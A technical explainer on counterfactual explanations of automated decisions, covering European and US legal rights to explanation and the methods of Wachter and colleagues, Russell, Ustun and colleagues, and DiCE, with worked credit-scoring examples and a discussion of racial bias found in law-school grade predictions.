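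The EU governments have agreed on their negotiating position, according to the Council of the EU's press release *Digital rulebook* (21 October 2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that negotiations can begin once the European Parliament has settled its own position. The present Article 22 still applies until the institutions agree on a new text.

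### A second right, in the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives people an explicit right to an explanation. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on output from a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III, which includes systems that assess creditworthiness. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision.

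Unlike the right under the GDPR, this one also covers decisions that are only partly automated, so it can help an applicant whose loan officer seriously considered the score before refusing her. It applies only where EU law does not already provide such a right. It does not require a counterfactual, although "the main elements of the decision" could include one.

It is less clear when people can start to use this right. The Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force in July postponed the duties for high-risk systems. For those in Annex III, the new date is 2 December 2027, which the governments had proposed in a draft described in Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes*. Article 86 is in a different chapter from these duties, which suggests that it already applies, but a company could argue that no system counts as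 high-risk until the postponed rules take effect.

### The American comparison

Lenders in the United States have had to give reasons for much longer, whether a person or a program decides. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses a consumer must state its specific principal reasons or tell her that she has 60 days to request them. It may not simply say that she failed to reach the qualifying score. In this respect American applicants are better off than Europeans, who have to ask for an explanation and may first have to argue about whether the decision was automated. But the American duty covers only credit, while the GDPR also applies to jobs, insurance and phone contracts. The lender also does not have to tell an applicant how much more she would have needed to earn.

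## How does the original method find a counterfactual?

A lender that wants to tell an applicant how much more she would have needed to earn has to get the figure from its model. If income were the only feature, an employee could try higher incomes until the decision changed. With twenty features, there are far too many combinations to try. Wachter and colleagues therefore treat the task as an optimisation problem, which can be solved with the same software used to train models.

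### The objective

The search keeps the model's weights fixed and looks for the altered input x′ that minimises the following sum, while λ (lambda) takes whatever value maximises it:

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the applicant's real data, x′ is the altered data, f(x′) is the model's score for the altered data, and y′ is the target score she needs. The squared term measures how far f(x′) is from the target, and the positive number λ sets how heavily that term counts. The distance d(x, x′) measures how far the altered data are from the real data.

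The two terms conflict. An unchanged application has a distance of zero but the wrong score, while a millionaire's application may have the right score but is very far from the original.

Maximising over λ gives the target priority over distance. If an altered application misses the target even slightly, the first term grows without limit as λ rises, which rules that application out. If it hits the target exactly, the first term is zero for every λ and only the distance remains. The solution is therefore the closest x′ for which f(x′) = y′. Russell (2019), in *Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations*, writes the problem directly as minimising distance subject to this constraint. The version with λ turns the constraint into a penalty, so that gradient-based software can minimise a single quantity.

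Because the gap is squared, a score above the target also counts as an error. This matters when a feature can only change in jumps. Suppose adding a guarantor would lift an applicant's score from just below the threshold to well above it. She would get the loan, but her score would be far above the target, so the search might pass over a good counterfactual. For this reason, Russell's own method only requires the score to end up on the right side of the boundary.

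### What counts as close

Consider a small credit model with two features, both in thousands of pounds:

score = 0.04 × income − 0.10 × debt − 1

The lender approves anyone who scores zero or more. An applicant who earns £30,000 and owes £4,000 scores 1.2 − 0.4 − 1 = −0.2, so the lender refuses her. She would reach zero with an income of £35,000, with a debt of £2,000, or with many combinations of smaller changes to both. The distance function determines which of these the search returns.

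A change of £1,000 is small for most people's income but may be large for their debt, so adding up the raw changes would be a poor choice. Wachter and colleagues put the features on a common scale with the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of people's values from the feature's median. For example, five people who earn 20, 25, 30, 40 and 200 thousand have a median income of 30 thousand. Their distances from it are 10, 5, 0, 10 and 170 thousand, so the MAD is 10 thousand. The standard deviation, a more common measure of spread, would be about 69 thousand because of the one very high earner. The MAD would stay the same even if that person earned ten times as much.

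The distance that Wachter and colleagues recommend divides the change in each feature by that feature's MAD and adds up the results:

d(x, x′) = sum over all features k of |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

Mathematicians call a sum of absolute differences the L1 or Manhattan distance, because it resembles the length of a walk along a grid of streets. Suppose the MAD is 10 for income and 2 for debt. Raising the applicant's income to £35,000 has a distance of 5/10 = 0.5, and cutting her debt to £2,000 has a distance of 2/2 = 1.0. The search returns the higher income because its distance is smaller.

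It also leaves the debt unchanged. One MAD of extra income adds 0.4 to the score, while one MAD less debt adds only 0.2. Under the L1 distance, the fifth £1,000 of extra income adds as much distance as the first, so switching from income to debt partway never gives a smaller total. Getting half the required increase in score from each, with an income of £32,500 and a debt of £3,000, would give a larger distance of 0.75. For any model that is a weighted sum, the smallest distance comes from changing only the feature that moves the score most per MAD.

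Euclidean distance, the ordinary straight-line kind, squares each change. The first thousand pounds of change in a feature adds 1 to the squared distance and the second adds 3, so the distance is smaller when the change is spread over several features. Without any weighting, the nearest approved application has an income of about £30,700 and a debt of about £2,300. Dividing by the MADs first gives £34,000 and £3,600. The weights affect which feature changes more, but both still change. The tendency to change only a few features comes from the L1 distance, and the MADs determine which ones.

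Dandl and Molnar, who cover the method in a textbook chapter, object that the L1 distance gives no advantage to sparse changes, because raising ten features by 1 each gives the same distance as raising one feature by 10. This is true of the distance alone. But the search also has to reach the target, and ten features will rarely all move the score equally well, so the L1 distance encourages sparsity even though it can't guarantee it. The objection is stronger for models with curved boundaries. If each further rise in income helps less than the one before, changing the debt as well may at some point reach the target with a smaller total distance.

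The weighting also prevents the choice of units from affecting the explanation. If the lender's database stored debt in pounds but income in thousands of pounds, the same model would multiply debt by 0.0001. The nearest application in unweighted Euclidean distance would then change to one with an income of almost exactly £35,000 and a debt about a penny lower. With the weighted distance, the nearest application stays the same because the MAD of debt rises by the same factor as the debt figures, from 2 to 2,000.

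Wachter and colleagues give another reason for the L1 distance, which applies to people checking their records for mistakes. They suggest treating errors in different fields as independent draws from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and allows occasional large errors. If the typical error size in each field is proportional to that field's MAD, the closest counterfactual is also the most probable set of mistakes that would account for the decision. This reason does not apply to an applicant who wants to know what she could realistically change, and Wachter and colleagues call the weighted L1 distance only a sensible first choice.

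### The loop

A computer can't set λ to infinity, so the search approximates the maximum by raising λ in stages. Wachter and colleagues describe the procedure in a few sentences. Lecture slides from the Politecnico di Torino (2024), which follow Molnar's textbook, set it out as an algorithm:

1. Choose a target score, a tolerance for missing it, and a low starting value for λ.
2. Start from a random x′.
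3. Keep λ fixed and change x′ step by step to lower the sum.
4. If the score is still outside the tolerance, raise λ and continue from the current x′.
5. When the score is close enough, store x′.
6. Start again from other random points, and keep the best result.

For the third step, Wachter and colleagues use Adam, a form of gradient descent commonly used to train models. It keeps a running record of recent slopes and uses it to set a separate step size for each number it adjusts. The researchers consider the choice of optimiser relatively unimportant, because any that could train the model seemed to work equally well. Some accounts substitute a different optimiser. LMU Munich's *Counterfactual Explanations (CEs)*, another set of lecture slides, names the Nelder–Mead method, which compares the sum at several points and needs no slopes.

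In the loan example, suppose λ is 10 and the random start is an income of £45,000 and a debt of £1,000. The model would approve this application easily, with a score of 0.7. From there, the sum rises by 0.66 for each extra thousand of income and falls by 1.9 for each extra thousand of debt, so the search lowers the income and raises the debt. Both changes bring x′ closer to the real applicant. Once the score drops below zero, lowering it further increases the first term, and the search settles where this increase offsets the reduction in distance.

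Random starts matter because the sum can have several low points for a neural network. A search that only moves toward lower values may stop at a low point that isn't the lowest and miss a closer counterfactual. The different end points can also serve as alternative explanations. When the model is itself a weighted sum, as Russell notes, the search has only one low point for any given λ, so every start leads to the same answer.

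Software that implements the method often departs from the original. Seldon's *Counterfactual Instances*, the documentation for one program, describes a search that starts from the person's real data. The program also applies λ to the distance instead of the squared gap, so a larger λ keeps the counterfactual closer to the real data, and λ has to fall for the score to reach the target. The program first tries values of λ from 0.1 down to 0.0000000001 to find a range that works, then repeatedly halves the range to find the largest λ that still produces a counterfactual.

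The same program can run without access to the model's internals. It changes each feature slightly, runs the model again to get a new score and estimates the slope from the difference. An outside auditor could therefore use it with only permission to submit test applications, although each step would require many of them.

### Why the search stops short

While λ is finite, the search does not quite reach the target. In the loan example, with a target of zero and the weighted L1 distance, an extra thousand pounds of income increases the distance by 0.1. It also reduces the penalty for missing the target, by an amount that shrinks as the score approaches zero. The search stops where the reduction in penalty equals the increase in distance, at a score of −1.25/λ.

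| λ | Income in the counterfactual | Score | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | £30,000 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 10 | £31,875 | −0.125 | 0.19 |
| 100 | £34,688 | −0.0125 | 0.47 |
| 1,000 | £34,969 | −0.00125 | 0.50 |

With λ at 5, the counterfactual is identical to the original application, because the penalty for missing the target is too small to justify any change. This remains so until λ exceeds 6.25. Above that, the counterfactual income rises towards £35,000 as λ increases but never reaches it. Even with λ at 1,000, the income is £31 too low, and the lender would still refuse the applicant if she earned that amount.

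With a linear score and squared Euclidean distance instead of L1, the search still closes only part of the gap, although it moves away from the original data for every λ, however small. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) derive the exact solution for this case in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*. In the loan example, with λ at 100 and no weighting of the features, their formula gives a counterfactual that closes 54 per cent of the gap.

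Russell warns that trying to avoid the problem by starting with a very large λ makes the search unstable, because the sum then forms a deep, narrow valley around the decision boundary. Increasing λ gradually is a compromise, and the tolerance determines when to stop. If the lender accepts any score within 0.01 of the target, the search can stop once λ reaches 125.

However, a counterfactual within the tolerance is not necessarily valid. At that point the score is −0.01, which is close enough to end the search but still a refusal. The lender can avoid this by aiming slightly past the threshold. With a target of 0.02 and the same tolerance, every acceptable score lies between 0.01 and 0.03, so every result is an approval. The search would return an income of £35,250, which overstates the necessary raise by £250. A larger margin would overstate it more. By default, Seldon's program aims for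 a probability of 1 with a tolerance of 0.05, so it accepts only counterfactuals to which the model gives at least a 95 per cent chance of the desired class. If a lender approves applicants at 50 per cent, such a counterfactual would describe someone far more creditworthy than the applicant needs to be, though users can lower the target.

### Five law students

Wachter and colleagues tested the method on data about American law students. The data come from a 1991 survey of 163 law schools, according to *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021). Wachter and colleagues used a reduced version with three features: race, undergraduate grade-point average (GPA) and score on the law school admission test (LSAT). They trained a small neural network to predict each student's first-year average grade, scaled so that 0 is the average for all students. Fairness researchers often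 use these data because models trained on them tend to be biased against black students.

For each of five students, the method searched for what would have to be different for the predicted grade to be 0, the average. Two had above-average predictions, so their counterfactuals describe changes that would lower their predicted grades.

With unweighted squared Euclidean distance, the search barely changed the grades and test scores, moving no GPA by more than 0.2 and no LSAT score by more than 0.1. It changed race instead. The data code white students as 0 and black students as 1, but the search treated the column as an ordinary number and returned values of 0.3, 0.9, −0.3, −0.4 and −1.0, none of which matches either code. Capping the values between 0 and 1 would have removed the negative ones but left the fractions.

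Wachter and colleagues therefore ran the search once with race fixed at 0 and once with it fixed at 1, and kept whichever counterfactual was closer. The table gives the results for three distance functions. Each entry lists GPA, LSAT score and race.

| Student (predicted grade) | Real data | Unweighted squared Euclidean | Squared Euclidean, scaled by standard deviation | L1, weighted by MAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
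| 1 (0.17) | 3.1, 39.0, 0 | 1.5, 38.4, 0 | 3.0, 34.0, 0 | 3.1, 34.0, 0 |
| 2 (0.54) | 3.7, 48.0, 0 | −1.6, 45.9, 0 | 3.5, 33.1, 0 | 3.7, 32.4, 0 |
| 3 (−0.77) | 3.3, 28.0, 1 | 5.3, 28.9, 0 | 3.4, 33.4, 0 | 3.3, 33.5, 0 |
| 4 (−0.83) | 2.4, 28.5, 1 | 4.8, 29.4, 0 | 2.6, 35.7, 0 | 2.4, 35.8, 0 |
| 5 (−0.57) | 2.7, 18.3, 0 | 8.4, 20.6, 0 | 2.9, 34.1, 0 | 2.7, 34.9, 0 |

Clamping corrected the race values but led to impossible grades. GPAs in the survey run from 1.5 to 4.0, but the unweighted distance produced four values outside that range, including −1.6 and 8.4. The fifth was 1.5, the lowest GPA in the data.

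The cause is the difference in scale between LSAT scores and GPAs. *Fair Generalized Linear Models with a Convex Penalty* (2022) reports that the middle half of the students have LSAT scores between 33 and 41 and GPAs between 3 and 3.5. A one-point difference is therefore small on the test and large in GPA, but the unweighted distance counts both equally. As a result, changing the GPA moved the prediction while adding little to the distance.

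Scaling by the standard deviation brought all the grades back into a normal range, but every student's GPA still changed a little. With the weighted L1 distance, the GPAs did not change at all. Three of the resulting counterfactuals change only the LSAT score and two change the score and race, so each can be stated in one sentence. The first student would have had an average prediction with an LSAT score of 34.0, and the third would have had one with a score of 33.5 if the student had also been "white".

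The L1 distance produced this simplicity only with clamping. Before clamping, it too gave most of the students a race of 0.1 or 0.2. Clamping is practical only when there are few categories. Dandl and Molnar calculate that six features with ten categories each would require a million separate runs.

The weighting formula also fails for yes-or-no features. Russell points out that the MAD of such a feature is always zero, since at least half of the people share the more common value. Dividing by zero is impossible, so race must have had some other weight, which Wachter and colleagues do not give. The same problem affects any feature for which more than half the people have the same value, such as the number of missed payments among customers who mostly pay on time.

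### What the changes of race show

Both black students received counterfactuals in which they were white. This shows that the network's predictions for them depended on race, because every change adds to the distance between the student and the counterfactual. If race had no effect on the prediction, changing it back would bring the counterfactual closer to the real student without changing the predicted grade, so the closest counterfactual would keep the student's race. The argument assumes that the search found the closest counterfactual, or at least one that it could not improve by restoring the student's race. Anyone with access to the model can check directly whether the predictions depend on race by changing race alone.

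The original predictions suggest the same bias. Student 3, who is black, has a better GPA than student 5, who is white, and an LSAT score almost ten points higher. The network nevertheless predicted a lower grade for student 3.

None of the white students' clamped counterfactuals includes a change in race, although the same network made their predictions. This doesn't show that race had no effect on those predictions, because a counterfactual can omit a feature that matters a great deal if changing another feature reaches the desired score with a smaller change. For example, the loan applicant's debt lowered her score by 0.4, but her explanation includes only her income because changing that was the smallest change that reached the threshold.

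Russell repeated the exercise with the same five students, a simpler model (logistic regression) and a search that can return several explanations for one person. Three of the students received only one explanation. The two white students with above-average predictions received more, and for each of them one explanation changed only race. If they had been black, the model would have predicted a below-average grade. One of the two had an LSAT score of 48, the highest possible according to *Counterfactual Situation Testing* (2025).

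Russell attributes the absence of race from some of the 2017 counterfactuals to the weights in the distance function. Only 6 per cent of the students in the data were black, so the function heavily penalised a change of race. He adds that the original method might never have revealed the racial bias if it had been slightly weaker, because changing the LSAT score would always have produced a closer counterfactual.

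Russell trained a different model, so his results do not establish what the 2017 network would have predicted for the white students if they had been black. But the discarded results from that network support a similar conclusion. The search had changed the race of all three white students, to 0.3, 0.9 and −1.0, before clamping removed these values to make the explanations readable. The values are meaningless as descriptions of people, but by the argument about distance they indicate that the network was sensitive to the race column for white students too.

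### Diabetes risk

Wachter and colleagues also tried the method on a medical dataset of 768 women of Pima heritage, a Native American population with a high rate of diabetes. The dataset has eight features, including age, body mass index and number of pregnancies. They trained a similar network to give each woman a risk score between 0 and 1, and searched for changes that would bring the score to 0.5.

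Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell used the weighted L1 distance again and capped every feature at the lowest and highest values in the training data. Capping rules out results like a GPA of 8.4, but not odd combinations of values that are each normal on their own, such as a 21-year-old with ten pregnancies.

The paper reports counterfactuals for three women. One would have had a score of 0.51 if her insulin level two hours after a glucose test had been 154.3, and another if it had been 169.5. The third would have needed a glucose concentration of 158.3 and an insulin level of 160.5. These counterfactuals are sparse, since each changes only one or two of the eight features. Wachter and colleagues compare them to the way doctors already explain risk, for example by telling patients that a body mass index above 40 puts them at greater risk of ill health. They see an advantage in counterfactuals,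 which can take a patient's other characteristics into account.

The scores are 0.51 rather than the target of 0.5 because the search allows a small tolerance. If the women's original scores were higher, the search stopped just short of the target, and a doctor who used 0.5 as the cut-off would still classify them as at risk. Wachter and colleagues give neither the original scores nor the original insulin levels.

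*Accurate Diabetes Risk Stratification Using Machine Learning* reports that 374 of the 768 women in these data have an insulin level of zero, which stands for a missing measurement. Wachter and colleagues do not mention how they handled these zeros. If they left them in, the network was trained on them as if they were real measurements, the MAD of insulin partly reflects how many tests were missing, and capping would allow a counterfactual with an insulin level of zero.

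A woman who learns only that a value of 154.3 would have changed her score also can't tell whether the model had a real measurement for her or none at all. Russell's explanations give the old value next to the new one. In one of his credit examples, an applicant would have got a good rating if an external risk estimate had been 72 rather than −9, the code for a missing record. The applicant can see that nothing else was wrong with her application, and that she should ask the lender to fill in the missing figure.

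## How can a search return several different counterfactuals?

If a counterfactual reveals a missing record, the applicant can try to have it corrected. But if she learns that she would have got the loan with an income of £35,000, when her recorded income is accurate and she can't earn more, she has nothing to contest or change. A smaller debt might also have been enough, but she won't learn that from a search that returns only the closest counterfactual.

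A lender can't easily guess which counterfactual an applicant needs. *GAM Coach* (2023) reports a study in which 41 online workers imagined that a lender had rejected them and used an interactive tool to look for a plan they could accept. They could tell the tool how hard each feature would be to change. They had marked the loan amount as "very easy" to change for six of the plans they chose, and as "impossible" to change for nine. Only eight people settled on one of the tool's default plans. Real applicants might behave differently, but they probably disagree at least as much about what they can change.

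Laugel, Jeyasothy and colleagues (2023) add in *Achieving Diversity in Counterfactual Explanations* that a single counterfactual hides a choice between conflicting criteria. A compromise between proximity and plausibility may achieve neither fully, and a layperson can't see that somebody chose that compromise. Laugel and colleagues would rather show her several counterfactuals and let her pick.

### Why restarting the search is not enough

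Starting Wachter and colleagues' search from different random points can't produce different counterfactuals when the model is a weighted sum. Even with a neural network, the search does nothing to make the results differ, because each run minimizes its own objective for a close counterfactual without taking the other runs' results into account.

Mothilal and colleagues tried random restarts on neural networks and requested up to ten counterfactuals per person. On bail data with only five features, most of the ten were duplicates or failed to change the decision. On data from the online lender LendingClub, nearly all were distinct and changed the decision, but they hardly differed in categories such as home ownership or the purpose of the loan.

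### Russell's integer program

Russell gets variety by solving the problem, forbidding the changes in the answer, and solving it again. His method requires a linear classifier, which compares a weighted sum with a threshold. The earlier credit model is one, and it can be extended with the applicant's payment history:

score = 0.04 × income − 0.10 × debt + 0.01 × months + 0.5 × never − 1.1

Here "months" is the number of months since the applicant last missed a payment, and "never" is 1 for people who have never missed one and 0 for everyone else. The applicant earns £30,000, owes £4,000 and missed a payment 10 months ago. Her score is −0.2, so the lender refuses her.

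The last two columns describe a single feature that can be either a number or a special value. Credit data contain many such features. In the home-equity data Russell used, which came from the credit-scoring company FICO, a −7 in the months column can mean that the person has no missed payments. If the model treated −7 as an ordinary number, someone with no missed payments would look much like someone who missed one this month.

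Separate columns solve that problem but allow impossible values. Setting "never" to 0.4 and leaving "months" at 10 would bring the applicant's score to exactly zero, although an applicant has either missed a payment or not. Russell prevents this with linear constraints. Each feature gets one on/off switch for "has a number" and one for each special value, and its switches must add up to 1. The numeric column can vary only when its switch is on, and otherwise holds a fixed placeholder.

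Together these constraints enclose a flat-sided shape that Russell calls the mixed polytope. The constraints still allow two switches to be half on, so he also requires every switch to be exactly 0 or 1. Any row that meets both requirements corresponds to a possible row in the original data.

The search is now an integer program, an optimisation problem in which some of the unknowns must be whole numbers. It minimises the weighted L1 distance from the real application, subject to these constraints and to the score reaching the threshold. It has no λ to tune, and its answer can't fall just short of the boundary.

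Standard solvers begin by ignoring the whole-number requirement, which makes the problem easy and shows how small the distance could be. If a switch comes out at 0.4, the solver splits the problem into one branch with the switch at 0 and another with it at 1. It discards any branch that can't improve on the best answer so far. When no branches remain, the best answer found must be the closest counterfactual.

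After each answer, Russell's program adds a ban for every change the answer made:

- If the answer altered a number, the program must leave that number alone, but it may still switch the feature to a special value.
- If the answer switched a feature to a special value, the program may not use that value again, but it may try others.
- If the answer moved a feature from a special value to a number, the program may not repeat that move.

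The program keeps earlier bans as it adds new ones, but drops a new ban if it would make the problem impossible to solve. The process ends when an answer repeats. For the applicant, suppose the MAD is 10 for income, 2 for debt and 10 for months, and that switching to "never" adds 1.5 to the distance.

| Solve | Change | Distance | What the program then bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Income of £35,000, not £30,000 | 0.5 | Any other income |
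| 2 | Debt of £2,000, not £4,000 | 1.0 | Any other debt |
| 3 | No missed payment, ever | 1.5 | The switch to "never" |
| 4 | Last missed payment 30 months ago, not 10 | 2.0 | Nothing, because no solution would remain |

A fifth solve would repeat the fourth, so the process stops. The applicant can't act on the third answer, but if she has in fact never missed a payment, it shows her which error to contest. From the fourth, she learns that waiting 20 months would be enough if nothing else changed.

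If the list has only one answer, every change in that answer was necessary, because the program stops after one answer only if it had to drop every ban. Three of the five law students got a list like this.

On the FICO data, the encoding turned 23 features into 56 columns. Running a separate search for every combination of categories, as Wachter and colleagues did for race, would have taken about four million runs. The early answers from Russell's method were mostly short, but the later ones became unwieldy. For one refused applicant, the first of eight answers changed three features and the last changed thirteen. The fifth changed only one, but it raised the average age of the applicant's credit records from 37 months to 352, or more than 29 years.

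Russell attributes the decline in later answers to the greedy procedure. A few large changes can bring an application almost to the decision boundary, and later answers keep those changes and vary only minor details. He suggests showing people only the start of the list. DiCE instead chooses all its counterfactuals together, and Mothilal and colleagues found that its sets were more diverse than those from Russell's method on linear models.

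### A list of permitted actions

Russell's program can suggest changing a person's race, which is useful evidence of bias but not something the person can act on. *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2018) considers only changes a person can make. For each feature, someone lists the permitted changes. Age might have none, a doctorate can be gained but not lost, and the number of credit cards must be a whole number. The solver chooses at most one change per feature and looks for the easiest combination that reaches the threshold.

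If no permitted action would get the applicant the loan, the solver proves it. Suppose she can earn at most £2,000 more, can repay at most £1,000 of her debt and cannot change her payment history. The extra income would add 0.08 to her score and the repayment 0.10, for a total of 0.18, but she needs 0.20. When a gradient-based search fails to find a counterfactual, one may still exist. The solver has more to check when there are more features and rules that link them, but in the researchers' experiments it took less than a tenth of a second per person.

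Both cost functions depend on where a change would place a person in the population. One compares the share of people who rank above her before and after the change, and takes the natural logarithm of the ratio. Moving from the 50th to the 55th percentile of income reduces that share from 50 to 45 per cent, which gives a cost of about 0.11. Moving from the 90th to the 95th halves the share and gives a cost of 0.69. The other function, meant for checking a whole model, takes the largest percentile shift among the changed features. If the lowest-cost action scores 0.25, the person has to move at least one feature by at least 25 percentiles to succeed.

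Ustun and colleagues generate several options by ruling out only answers that change exactly the same set of features as an earlier one. After an answer that raises income alone, the next may still raise income if it also reduces debt. In the credit example, with the earlier MAD distance, steps of £500 and a fixed payment history, the second answer would be an income of £34,000 and a debt of £3,500, a compromise that Russell's rule would skip.

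The weaker ban can also produce near-duplicates. In one list from the researchers' experiments, a credit card customer could gain approval by paying $790, or by paying $775 and having one fewer month of low spending. *DCFO* (2025), a method for explaining why a data point is an outlier, avoids some of this repetition by dividing the data space into regions and accepting only one counterfactual from each.

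### What the proofs revealed, and what they missed

Ustun and colleagues used their solver to check whole models for recourse, a person's ability to get a better decision by changing something within their control. On data about 30,000 credit card customers, they trained several models with increasingly strong penalties for using more features. The error rate barely changed, but under some of the models, certain people had no permitted change that would get them approved. The cause was a feature that recorded whether someone had ever defaulted, which nobody can undo. A lender could replace it with one that records only recent defaults.

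Another experiment used a model trained without anyone under 35. For the typical young adult whom this model refused, the easiest action that would reverse the decision required a shift of 66 percentiles in some feature, compared with 14 under a model trained on all ages.

An exact solver also reproduces a model's mistakes. For one 28-year-old, the changes that would have led to approval included an additional payment made 60 to 89 days late, because the model gave such payments a positive weight. That is bad advice, but it would alert an auditor to a problem with the model.

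The proofs are also only as reliable as the list of permitted actions. Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction without Preclusion*, tested the method on the FICO data with rules that connect features. One such rule is that someone who gains two years of account history also becomes two years older. Under these rules, 22.2 per cent of the applicants whom a linear model refused had no way to be approved. When the researchers enforced only simple rules about individual features, Ustun's method appeared to offer about 99 per cent of them a way to be approved. In the main test, it gave 41.1 per cent of refused applicants an action that broke at least one rule.

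If no action works under a lenient list of rules, none will work under a stricter one. A proof that someone has no recourse therefore still holds when the lender adds rules, but a recommended action may no longer work.

Kothari and colleagues instead list every row that a person could reach under the rules and run the model on each. In their simplest example, a model uses only whether someone has applied before and whether she is at least 60. Neither answer can change from "yes" to "no", so a refused applicant with two "yes" answers can't reach any other row. The method works for any model without access to its internals, but it can prove that someone has no recourse only when every feature has a limited set of possible values.

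By default, Ustun and colleagues treat a shift of one percentile as equally hard for every feature and every person. Yadav, Hase and Bansal (2021), in *Low-Cost Algorithmic Recourse for Users With Uncertain Cost Functions*, argue that such a shared cost function will misrepresent the costs many people face. They also doubt that diversity is the right goal, since a person needs only one option that is low-cost for her, and a list can vary every feature without including one. Their method randomly samples many plausible sets of personal costs and looks for a list of options whose lowest cost, averaged over those sets, is as small as possible.

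In a study by Yadav and colleagues, people comparing recommendations preferred this method's 57 per cent of the time and those of Ustun's method 25 per cent. This is a good argument against variety for its own sake. However, the method has to guess how difficult people would find each change, whereas participants in the *GAM Coach* study could state this themselves.

### Which models a solver can handle

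Both integer programs need a model whose score can be written as a weighted sum. This includes logistic regression, which is common in credit scoring, and some nonlinear models. The models in *GAM Coach* divide each feature into ranges and add a fixed number of points for the range that contains the feature's value, plus points for some pairs of features. Whether to choose each range is a yes-or-no decision, so a solver can find the exact optimum, exclude it and solve again for another plan. On data with 120 features, each plan took between half a second and three seconds in a web browser.

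Exact solvers also exist for collections of decision trees, and *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles* (2026) compares several. But the integer program grows with the complexity of the decision boundary, and Kothari and colleagues warn that it may be too big to solve for large tree collections and deep neural networks. Ustun and colleagues suggest replacing such a model with a linear approximation near the applicant's data. The solver may still find a change that works, and the lender can check it by running the real model, but the solver can no longer prove that no such change exists.

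## How does DiCE choose a set of counterfactuals?

Mothilal and colleagues wanted diverse counterfactuals for neural networks, which Russell's integer program can't handle, so they went back to gradient-based search. Their method, DiCE (Diverse Counterfactual Explanations), adjusts a user-chosen number of counterfactuals, k, together and rewards them for differing from one another. The model has to be differentiable, meaning that the search can compute how the model's score changes with each input. The 2020 paper also assumes that the model has two possible outcomes.

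### One loss for the whole set

DiCE looks for the counterfactuals c₁ to cₖ that make this sum as small as possible:

mean prediction loss + λ1 × mean distance to x − λ2 × diversity

The prediction loss measures how far the model is from giving a counterfactual the desired decision. DiCE uses the distance that Wachter and colleagues recommended, but averages over the features instead of adding them up. In the two-feature loan example, where the MAD is 10 for income and 2 for debt (both in thousands of pounds), raising only the income from £30,000 to £35,000 gives a distance of (0.5 + 0)/2 = 0.25. For a categorical feature such as occupation, DiCE counts a change as 1 and no change as 0.

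DiCE subtracts the diversity term so that more diverse sets of counterfactuals have a lower total loss. Without this term, the counterfactuals could turn out nearly identical, as they can when a search restarts from random points.

Mothilal and colleagues set λ1 to 0.5 and λ2 to 1 after comparing how close and how varied the results were across a grid of values. They kept these weights for everyone because they thought it problematic to give people explanations generated under different settings. Wachter and colleagues' search raises the weight on the prediction for each person until the score comes close enough to the target. DiCE lacks this safeguard, so if the distance term is too heavy in a particular case, the loss can be lowest for an application that the lender would still refuse.

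### The diversity score

DiCE's diversity score comes from determinantal point processes (DPPs), probability models for selecting varied subsets from a larger collection. A DPP uses a determinant, a single number computed from a square table, to make a subset more likely when its members are unlike one another. DiCE uses only the determinant and doesn't draw random subsets from a DPP.

The table, K, holds the similarity of every pair of counterfactuals:

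Kᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + dist(cᵢ, cⱼ))

Two identical counterfactuals have a similarity of 1, and two at a distance of 1 have a similarity of 0.5. Every counterfactual is identical to itself, so the diagonal of the table is all ones. For a pair, the determinant is the product of the two diagonal entries minus the product of the other two, which equals 1 minus the squared similarity.

In the loan example, an income of £35,000 with the debt unchanged at £4,000 would be enough, and so would a debt of £2,000 with the income unchanged at £30,000. These two counterfactuals differ by 0.5 MADs in income and 1 MAD in debt, so their distance is 0.75 and their similarity is 1/1.75, or about 0.57. The diversity score is 1 − 0.57², or about 0.67. If the second counterfactual were instead an income of £36,000 with the debt unchanged, the distance would be 0.05, the similarity 0.95 and the score about 0.09.

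Two identical counterfactuals produce identical rows in the table, and a table with two identical rows has a determinant of zero. Adding a near-duplicate can therefore sharply lower the score of a good set. Adding the £36,000 income to the first pair, for example, lowers the score from 0.67 to about 0.06, even though the set still contains both useful options.

An average of the distances between pairs would penalise duplicates less than the determinant does. Suppose DiCE returned the £35,000 income twice and the £2,000 debt once. Two of the three pairs would still be well separated, so the average would be fairly high, but the determinant would be zero. An exact zero could cause numerical problems, so Mothilal and colleagues add small random amounts to the diagonal before computing the determinant.

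The diversity score can't rise above 1, which limits how much DiCE gains from pushing counterfactuals apart. Increasing the distance between two of them from 0.75 to 3 raises the score from 0.67 to 0.94, but a further increase to 9 raises it only to 0.99. Distance from the applicant's own data adds to the loss at a constant rate.

However, scores for sets of different sizes aren't comparable. If every pair were 0.75 apart, a set of two would score 0.67, a set of four 0.21, and a set of ten, which would need more than two features, about 0.003. Since λ2 stays at 1, a large set must be spread much more widely than a small one to get the same reward.

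### The hinge loss

DiCE also changes how the search measures the prediction. A simple choice would be the gap between the model's probability and 1, but that gap keeps shrinking long after the lender would have said yes. Mothilal and colleagues wanted to avoid this because it encourages large changes that people would find harder to make. They use a hinge loss, which becomes zero once the model is confident enough:

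max(0, 1 − z × logit)

Here z is 1 if the desired class is 1, and −1 if it is 0. The logit is the model's raw output before it becomes a probability. A logit of 0 corresponds to a probability of 0.5, the usual threshold.

If the loan score is a logit, an income of £60,000 with £4,000 of debt gives a logit of 1, or a probability of about 0.73, and an income of £100,000 gives about 0.93. A loss that measured the gap between the probability and 1 would still be smaller for the higher income. The hinge loss is zero for both, so the choice depends on the distance term, which is smaller for the lower income. In the DiCE experiments, continuous features such as income sometimes went to their extreme values under other losses but not under the hinge loss.

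Still, minimising the formula can push a counterfactual further than approval requires, because the hinge loss reaches zero at a logit of 1, not at the threshold of 0. The loan example can be worked by hand for a single counterfactual, which has no diversity term, with the features left in thousands of pounds. Each extra £1,000 of income lowers the hinge loss by 0.04 and adds 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025 to the distance term. The total therefore keeps falling until the hinge loss reaches zero at an income of £60,000, although the lender would have approved the applicant at £35,000.

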